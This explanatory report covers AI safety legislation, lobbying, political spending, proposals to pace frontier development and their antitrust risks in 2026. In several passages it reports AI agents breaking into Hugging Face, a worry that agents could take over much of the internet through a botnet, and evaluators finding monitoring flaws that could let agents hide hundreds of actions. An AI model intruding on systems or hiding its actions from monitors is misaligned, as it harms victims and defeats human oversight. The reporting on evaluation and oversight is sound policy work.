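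In a 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI proposed that California treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code or had a testing agreement with the federal government's CAISI. This would have given companies another reason to accept government testing, while exempting them from any additional California requirements.

### The testing duties in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. By September it had three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) and imposes greater duties on larger developers.

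Any developer of such a model would have to publish a report on it, including risk assessment results, by the time it is released, and tell the Commerce Department about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire a third party to check its compliance every year. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to retain a federally licensed independent verification organisation.

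The annual audit has the same weakness as Responsible Care's certificates, since a company can comply perfectly with a poor framework. The licensed verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard leaves the verifier a great deal of discretion.

The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would help keep verifiers strict. A verifier would have access to unredacted records and staff, report at least every six months, and send each report to the developer and the government at the same time. INPO, by contrast, takes its findings to a nuclear plant's managers first. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But the bill also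 shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a careless one would risk little beyond losing its licence.

These duties do not require an outsider to test every model before release. A developer could launch a model between two reports, relying on its own assessment, although the government could order an extra review after a major change. Competing developers would not have to share anything with one another. The bill could still encourage shared testing indirectly, since several developers could hire the same verifier, and their frameworks would have to draw on widely accepted industry practices. Guidance from the Forum or a standard from SAFA might therefore gain some legal force.

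If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Violations could bring penalties of $10 million a day. In exchange, states could not impose their own requirements for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting.

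Progress on legislation has been slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. It also quoted Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, who saw support for disclosure and third-party auditing among both large developers and safety advocates. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws.

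### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been showing its own draft AI safety bill to a few congressional offices when Politico published it on 16 October 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that the draft put the framework the company had released in June into legislative language, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
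|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Verifiers with a federal licence | Evaluators that register with Commerce but need no licence |
| Harm needed to block a model | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Causes that count | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes; escape from control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; escape from control |
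| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary, with court review afterwards | A federal judge, if Commerce makes the case |
| Stricter rules later | Commerce can set and update minimum requirements | Congress has to pass a new law |
| State laws | Overrides rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting | Overrides the same rules, and bars states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Much of the early criticism concerned the threshold. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could do nothing about a model likely to kill only a few people. That overstates the problem, because the duties to test and report would apply anyway. The FRONTIER Act also uses the same numbers, and both bills probably took them from California's laws. But Anthropic's list of causes is narrower. A model that helped someone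 build a chemical weapon would count under the FRONTIER Act, but apparently not under Anthropic's draft.

The more important difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets Commerce stop the model first and defend its decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft requires it to win in court first. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the judge would give no deference to Commerce or to the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model in use. The July intrusion at Hugging Face lasted four days. Judges can act that quickly in an emergency, but a department that had to prove its case from scratch might not be ready.

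The requirements for evaluators are also weaker. Companies could choose and pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result, and evaluators would vouch for their own competence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expects them to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. Licensed verifiers would face the same temptation, but they could lose their licences.

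Bullock nevertheless called Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had proposed, according to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thought the bill's rules on auditors' access to information were better than the FRONTIER Act's. Hashim also preferred the bill's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Bullock saw a respectable reason to limit Commerce's powers, since a president could use them against a company he disliked.

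Anthropic has more reason than most developers to worry that emergency orders could be abused. The administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026, before the June order against its models. The FRONTIER Act does guard against abuse, through short-lived orders, written reasons and a quick hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order. Even so, 45 days without a flagship model would be very expensive for a company that depends on selling access. But the public may be harmed more by a delayed order than by a mistaken one, so the FRONTIER Act's approach of issuing the order before the hearing seems better for emergencies.

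Both bills would bar federal officials from using other routes to suspend a model over catastrophic risk, but neither would clearly prevent another order like the one in June, which rested on national security grounds. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company's draft would leave the government's national security and export control powers in place. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces his response at length.

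On 18 October Cimino promised changes to the draft, conceding that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough". He said Anthropic wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a laboratory can shut down its models. The company would also review the thresholds and ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. The draft already let courts halt a model's internal use, which he described as an adjustment after the summer's incidents, although the FRONTIER Act had included such a power in July. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, raised the opposite concern, warning that a low threshold for counting as a frontier developer would hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

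Sacks had a point about the threshold, at least under Anthropic's June framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the framework covered developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A company that spends $1.5 billion a year, or $4.5 billion over three years, would need outside evaluators under Anthropic's framework. Under the FRONTIER Act it would need only the annual audit, because it would fall well short of the $10 billion that triggers licensed verification. Anthropic's approach would therefore reach more companies but demand less of each.

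Anthropic's position on state laws has also shifted, though less than it first appears. In June 2025 Amodei argued in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation and asked for federal transparency rules, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported. In June 2026 the company wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Its position therefore always allowed for a federal override in principle, but it changed how strong a federal law it would accept in return.

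### Trade associations

A developer can oppose a bill through a trade group rather than under its own name. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, lobbied against SB 1047 and SB 53, and the Consumer Technology Association also worked against SB 53. The Chamber of Progress's corporate partners have included Google and Amazon, though it says they have no vote or veto over its positions.

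Opposing a bill through an industry association suits a company with mixed feelings about it. If the association wins, the company avoids the cost of the law, and if the association embarrasses itself, the company can say that it never took that position. Legislators hear opposition that seems to come from the whole industry, although Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 in 2025 showed that developers were divided.

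But an association's letter is poor evidence of any one member's view, for the reason Swenson found with Medicare. Google may have agreed with the campaign against SB 53, ignored it or quietly preferred a different outcome. The letter is also poor evidence of the views of members that sell AI products without building frontier models, since SB 53 barely affected them and their association opposed it anyway.

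### Rival political funds

Much of the disagreement took the form of spending on the 2026 midterm elections. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

| Fund | Main backers | Money | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife; the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Raised $125 million in 2025 by its own account; spent at least $54 million | Federal rules in place of state ones |
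| Public First | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised; other supporters of regulation | Spent more than $63 million | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Meta's political spending, including the American Technology Excellence Project | Meta | Invested $65 million, then withdrew $25 million | Partly to resist state regulation |

The figures come from different kinds of records and are not fully consistent. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) gives the sums that the two large networks raised, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives what they spent. Public First reported its own spending figure. In its federal filing, Leading the Future's main committee reported raising only $50.3 million directly, according to HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the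 Midterms* (2026). The report of Meta's withdrawal is based on a post by the reporter Teddy Schleifer.

Brockman gave as an individual, while Anthropic gave company money. The Brockmans put $25 million into Leading the Future, and in September he backed out of giving $25 million more, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the couple's total political giving at $50 million. Most of it went to Republican campaigns, and not all of it was about AI.

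Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought that the attack at first helped Bores, who was far behind in a crowded Democratic primary for Congress. The fund spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost in June 2026, after about seven months as the target of a well-known enemy. His defeat was the industry's clearest success, though he may have lost for other reasons.

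In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future apparently won (about 85 per cent), with two races still uncalled, against ten of Public First's 17 (about 59 per cent). The difference is weak evidence of which fund was more effective, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. Its candidates in riskier races lost. Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, lost although two industry-linked committees had spent $4.8 million on her, according to UA.News. Both networks had also largely withdrawn by November. Election filings that The Intercept analysed in October show $50.7 million going into the primaries, and only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending going to contested general elections.

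The results matter more for legislation than the win rates do. Democrats won a majority in the House, and its new members include Wiener, whom Public First supported with $3 million, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Companies that want Congress to override state laws now have a reason to hurry, since the terms may get worse for them in January. That could explain why Anthropic was circulating a compromise in the autumn. The compromise could equally have been, as Cimino said, a response to congressional offices that wanted to see the June proposals as a bill.

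Leading the Future supported at least one politician who wanted regulation. It backed Obernolte in his June primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026), and seven weeks later he introduced the FRONTIER Act. His bill would override state frontier laws, which is what the fund mainly wanted, but it also includes verifiers and emergency orders, which most of the fund's donors probably did not want.

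### Where commercial interest explains the positions

Meta's positions are the easiest to predict. It objected to SB 1047, which would have made it harder to publish open weights. SB 53 mostly required documents of a kind Meta had already begun to publish, and Meta called it a step towards balanced regulation. In Europe, Meta refused to sign the code, which would have added testing and copyright duties that other developers accepted for legal certainty. Its withdrawal of political money also makes commercial sense if the spending had stopped producing results, as exit polls on AI and data centres suggested.

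Google and Microsoft benefited from signing the code because they sell cloud services to European businesses, which want suppliers that comply with European law. Google signed despite complaining publicly that the EU's rules could slow AI development in Europe.

In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits, but two years later it backed a federal framework with stricter checks. Commercial interest can explain the change. In 2024 the alternative to SB 1047 was almost no regulation. By September 2026 the alternative to a federal framework was several state laws, plus a White House that had already restricted the launch of GPT-5.6. A single federal law with deadlines and a right of appeal seems less burdensome. The executive order for an industry regulator had also stalled, so Congress was the most likely source of such a law.

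The weakness in this explanation is that it was made after the event. If OpenAI had opposed the FRONTIER Act, the cost of verifiers would have served as the explanation. A better test is whether OpenAI keeps supporting a federal bill if the new House removes the override of state laws, since the company would then bear the costs without the main benefit.

Anthropic had published its own safety policy for two years when it endorsed SB 53, so the law required little new work from it. Some critics see the endorsement as an attempt to raise rivals' costs. That explanation doesn't fit SB 53 well, because OpenAI, Google and Meta had published similar policies by then and would not have paid much more than Anthropic to comply. It fits the federal proposals slightly better, as the worked example of a $1.5 billion developer suggests, but Anthropic's main competitors would have the same duties as Anthropic.

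The $40 million that Anthropic gave to Public First is harder to explain by profit. Stricter laws would bind Anthropic too, and the donation risked worsening its relations with an administration that had already banned it from the Pentagon. The company may have gained some goodwill among customers and staff, and it probably hopes for rules that reward careful companies, but conviction is at least as plausible a motive. In the same year, Anthropic wrote a bill that would make it harder for the government to stop a dangerous model, including one of Anthropic's. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, concluded that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than the government's inability to restrain everyone else. His conclusion fits both decisions, since a company can want rules for its whole industry and still distrust the officials who would apply them.

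Musk's support for SB 1047 is also hard to explain as self-interest. xAI was building models large enough to fall under the bill and had no established safety programme to give it a head start. As a company behind its rivals, it might have gained from a law that slowed them, but the bill would have slowed xAI too, and Musk had been warning about AI for a decade. In Europe, safety testing was not xAI's main commercial objection to regulation. The company accepted the chapter on testing dangerous models in the EU's code of practice and rejected the rest, complaining in particular about copyright.

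These disputes have not kept OpenAI and Anthropic from working together. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, the same month the two companies published their tests of each other's models. They discussed their cross-testing contract early in 2026, while Brockman's fund and Anthropic's were preparing to oppose each other in Bores's election. Three months after Bores lost, both companies were planning SAFA with Google. It probably helped that the money on one side was Brockman's own, so neither company had to treat the other as an election opponent.

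## Proposals to slow development together, and antitrust law

OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's models during a political fight because they lost few sales by doing so. They would lose far more by slowing development together. The industry uses the term "pacing" for deliberately improving models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. A developer that does this gives up part of what its customers pay for and has to trust its rivals to slow down too. Several chief executives endorsed pacing in 2026, but they do not appear to have agreed on any limit, and American antitrust law gives them some reason not to.

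### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 people at companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed it (Nolan, 2026). Willison gives a later total of 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

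The letter's signatories wanted the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would be better off if both cooperated. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but its statement put the need for a slower pace "at some point in the future" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

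Anthropic's chief executive wanted to start sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work was falling behind. He also cited the Hugging Face intrusion, worrying that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He hoped to gain a year or two to make models safer before they reached critical levels of capability, without halting training.

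Amodei's plan had three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check whether it kept its promises. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent they could verify it. Anthropic promised to take the first step alone. Amodei warned that some of the coordination in the second step would be "legally challenging" without government support.

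### What the other chief executives agreed to

Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed "variations" of the proposal within hours. Of the three, only Altman made a concrete promise, which was to give independent evaluators the same employee-level access at OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither reply was a full endorsement of the plan. Zuckerberg and Huang did not support it.

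Amodei had a commercial interest in a joint slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If everyone slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. By that reasoning, Musk and Hassabis, whose companies were behind, should have objected, but they didn't. Their support may have been sincere, or it may have been easy to give because neither promised to slow development.

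Amodei did not get the government support he wanted. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development, which is understandable because Amodei also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China.

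In November, Amodei shifted his emphasis from agreements among companies to legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. He still considered a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable". On 3 December, Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for capability as well as a race for safety.

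### Evaluators with employee-like access

OpenAI had already tried a version of the first step. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into the company from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could read internal code and documents and question some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI later told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its safeguards in live use, but they had not verified this.

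Someone sending prompts to a finished model could hardly have found these faults. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during development, long before a normal pre-release test. Apollo benefits from this argument because it performs embedded evaluations, but the results of the OpenAI trial support the argument.

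The trial also showed a problem with how results are published. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had removed.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Under the terms described in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic cannot block their findings. It can ask them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture, but METR can then tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Evaluators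 on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

Critics doubt METR's independence. Sacks called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). METR says that it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* replies that some of its money comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, who is Amodei's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These ties are a good reason for Anthropic to admit a second team with no such connections, though they don't show that either evaluator has been lenient.

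On 16 November, OpenAI signed up four testers: Apollo, METR, the non-profit laboratory Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. It called them a first phase, so it may still extend them. In early December, Anthropic had kept its promise with one team and OpenAI had kept part of its own. Neither Musk nor Hassabis appears to have made such a promise.

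### Why a joint delay is riskier than a joint standard

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Typically, the plaintiff must show harm to competition. The companies can then answer that the agreement also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

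A few kinds of agreement, including fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts do not consider any justification for them. Lawfare, a legal publication, applied this distinction to a joint pause in AI development in June 2026. It quoted Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. The more precisely rivals write those terms, the more the document resembles a detailed agreement about when they will release products, so the detail that would make a pause work also makes it legally risky.

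A court might not treat slower improvement as a limit on output, because developers would still sell as much access to their existing models as customers wanted, and only the next model would arrive later. The court might then use the rule of reason, but the companies would still need to show a benefit that the law recognises.

Joint standards usually carry less antitrust risk than agreements to slow development. If three developers adopt the same test for biological risk, customers can compare their models more easily, and each developer remains free to release when it likes. A standard becomes an antitrust problem when competitors use it against a rival. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after volunteers, one of them an executive of a rival manufacturer, issued an interpretation of its boiler code that made a competitor's safety device look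 unsafe. SAFA would face the same risk if its founders' staff judged other companies' models.

### Safety arguments in two older cases

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap work and dangerous buildings. Without deciding whether this was true, the Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, so a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

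Amodei's case for limiting the pace of development is close to the engineers' argument, because he thinks a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. Developers would do better to argue that a common safety threshold increases competition. Banks and hospitals that distrust all AI models might buy more of them if every model had passed a credible test. A court could consider that benefit under the rule of reason, though it would ask why the test also required every developer to wait.

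In 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed since the 1950s to delay pollution controls rather than compete on them. The companies allegedly shared patents and agreed that none would install a new device before the others. According to the complaint, they told California officials that exhaust controls were not feasible before the 1967 model year, although they could have fitted them a year earlier.

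The companies settled within the year without admitting anything, so no court ruled on whether the agreement was legal. The case differs from pacing because the carmakers were accused of delaying a protection for the public, while AI developers would be delaying the source of the danger. But it shows how joint safety work can go wrong, since the carmakers' shared research looked helpful but allegedly assured each of them that nobody would do better. A common testing standard could have the same effect if AI developers treated it as the most they had to do.

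### Legal protection that already exists

Companies that lose an antitrust suit normally pay three times the damage they caused. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, a standards body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of its work pays only the actual damage, and courts must judge its standard-setting under the rule of reason. The body must be open and balanced and have an appeals process. SAFA could gain this protection if it registered and if a board dominated by three founders counted as balanced, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would not, because the protection doesn't extend to companies that take part in a standards body.

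An older law on joint research offers similar protection to the companies themselves. It covers testing and the exchange of research results, so a registered project to test models might qualify. It excludes agreements that restrict how members market their products, which would probably rule out a joint delay.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2020 six drug companies received one that let them share information about factories for Covid-19 antibody treatments. The letters do not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and the department can change its mind.

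### The request for a waiver

CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes Amodei asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Miller understands this to mean discussions of joint limits on the pace of development. A promise by the administration not to prosecute would not have been enough, since customers could still sue. Only Congress can create a full exemption. The Defense Production Act already gives the president a limited power, under which companies that join a government-approved voluntary agreement can use the agreement as a defence in antitrust suits. To use this power, the president would have to find a threat to national defence, but Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

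Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The two companies partly agreed, since Amodei also wrote that developers "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei wanted the waiver for limits on pace, whereas Altman meant safety requirements, which carry less antitrust risk.

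FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the combination would protect them from new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that he gave this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Several antitrust experts thought existing law already allowed coordination to prevent a catastrophe. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* found similar resistance in Congress.

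In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, leaving companies with less guidance. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, has submitted a comment asking the agencies for new guidance that covers joint safety testing. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* called for similar clarity before the dispute over pacing began.

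### The subscribers' class action

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (under the name SpaceXAI) in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They seek triple damages and a court order against the agreement.

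Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no leaked documents. The plaintiffs rely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and OpenAI's decision to proceed without one as evidence of intent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they trace the coordination to the employees' letter and its remark about competitive pressure.

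The plaintiffs' legal theory closely follows the engineers' case. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The plaintiffs still have to prove that there was an agreement. Companies may legally make the same choice independently, and "Dario is right" is weak evidence that anyone accepted a proposal. The plaintiffs also have to show that progress slowed, but Google, OpenAI and xAI all had newer models by early December. Damages could still be large. Suppose that 20 million subscribers paid $20 a month for six months, or $2.4 billion in total. If a jury found that slower progress had reduced the value of those subscriptions by 5 per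 cent, the damages would be $120 million, tripled to $360 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies.

According to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), a judge refused in November to let SpaceXAI separate its part of what appears to be the same case. The class was still only proposed, so the suit was at an early stage.

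### Forms of shared testing by legal risk

That suit's outcome will probably matter most for agreements about the pace of development. Courts have not yet ruled on shared testing between AI developers, but their rulings in other industries suggest a rough order.

| Form of cooperation | Likely legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common methods and ratings | Low | Each company still decides what to test and when to release |
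| Cross-testing of released models | Low | The models are already on sale |
| Separate contracts with the same outside evaluator | Low | The rivals agree on nothing with each other, provided the evaluator does not carry plans between them |
| Exchanged findings about attacks and faults | Low to moderate | The agencies accept sharing of cyber threats, but findings may reveal future products |
| Cross-testing before release | Moderate | A rival learns what the next product can do and when it may arrive |
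| A common tester that can delay a release | Moderate to high | Competitors may control one another's access to the market, unless a law requires the test |
| An agreed limit on pace | High | Rivals decide together how fast to improve their products |

OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025, and a March 2026 analysis in Lawfare suggested that they may have done so because they feared regulators. A wish to protect trade secrets explains the choice equally well.

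METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It can safely report whether each company follows its own policy. But if the two companies used METR to check that neither was developing AI faster than an agreed limit, its reports could become evidence of a conspiracy.

### Whether antitrust is the real obstacle

Antitrust law explains little of the developers' reluctance to test together. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their exchange without a waiver, the Frontier Model Forum's members have shared threat information since 2025, and three companies planned SAFA while Amodei was still asking for permission. The law may have slowed them down, since the sharing agreement took about a year to prepare. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and argue that safety talks can proceed without one, which is true of most such talks.

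They are less convincing on limits to pace. The lawsuit shows that even publicly supporting such limits can get a company sued, and no existing procedure clearly protects rivals that agree to wait. But removing the legal risk would not produce a slowdown, because Meta and the White House both opposed coordination. Any developer can also legally slow down alone. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face intrusion and again in September. Fear of losing customers to a rival stops companies from pausing for longer.

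Pre-release cross-testing is the hardest case to judge. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even collaboration that is clearly beneficial. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that the damage is hard to see because companies narrow or abandon such plans before anyone hears of them. The companies could gauge the risk by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter on a specific plan to test one another's unreleased models. If the department refused, they could reasonably blame the law. It is not clear that any of them has requested such a letter.

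## Broad safety pledges and what signing them requires

A general safety pledge exposes developers to much less legal risk than an agreement on the pace of development. Each company makes promises about the safety of its own models, usually at a government's invitation, so an antitrust plaintiff has little to challenge. In the autumn of 2026, developers backed three such pledges: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, the Paris call for AI safety and security on 9 November, and the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December.

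### The White House Accord

The Accord is one page long. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole arrangement.

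The most concrete promise, in the first layer, is that the companies will make sure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Several developers' agents had done so that year. Outsiders can often tell when a company has failed to keep this promise, because the victim notices, but the Accord sets no penalty for failure.

The auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. For example, if a developer requires staff to review every monitoring alert within seven days and they always do so in six, an auditor can pass the company, even though an intrusion like the four-day one at Hugging Face could end before anyone reviewed the alert. A good auditor would criticise the rule itself, but the Accord doesn't require that. The Accord also doesn't create a common auditor or a single testing method,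 as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so the six audits may not be comparable.

The Accord draws on both sides of the industry's argument about coordination. It opens with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is close to Mark Zuckerberg's view. It also commits the companies to meeting and setting standards together, a mild version of what the organisers of SAFA wanted. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step".

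### The Paris call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 people, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, at the Paris meeting. Published lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out Sakana AI.

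The wording also differs between versions. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and the French version include "verification" among the matters needing immediate results, but the Canadian text doesn't. Canada may have posted an earlier draft.

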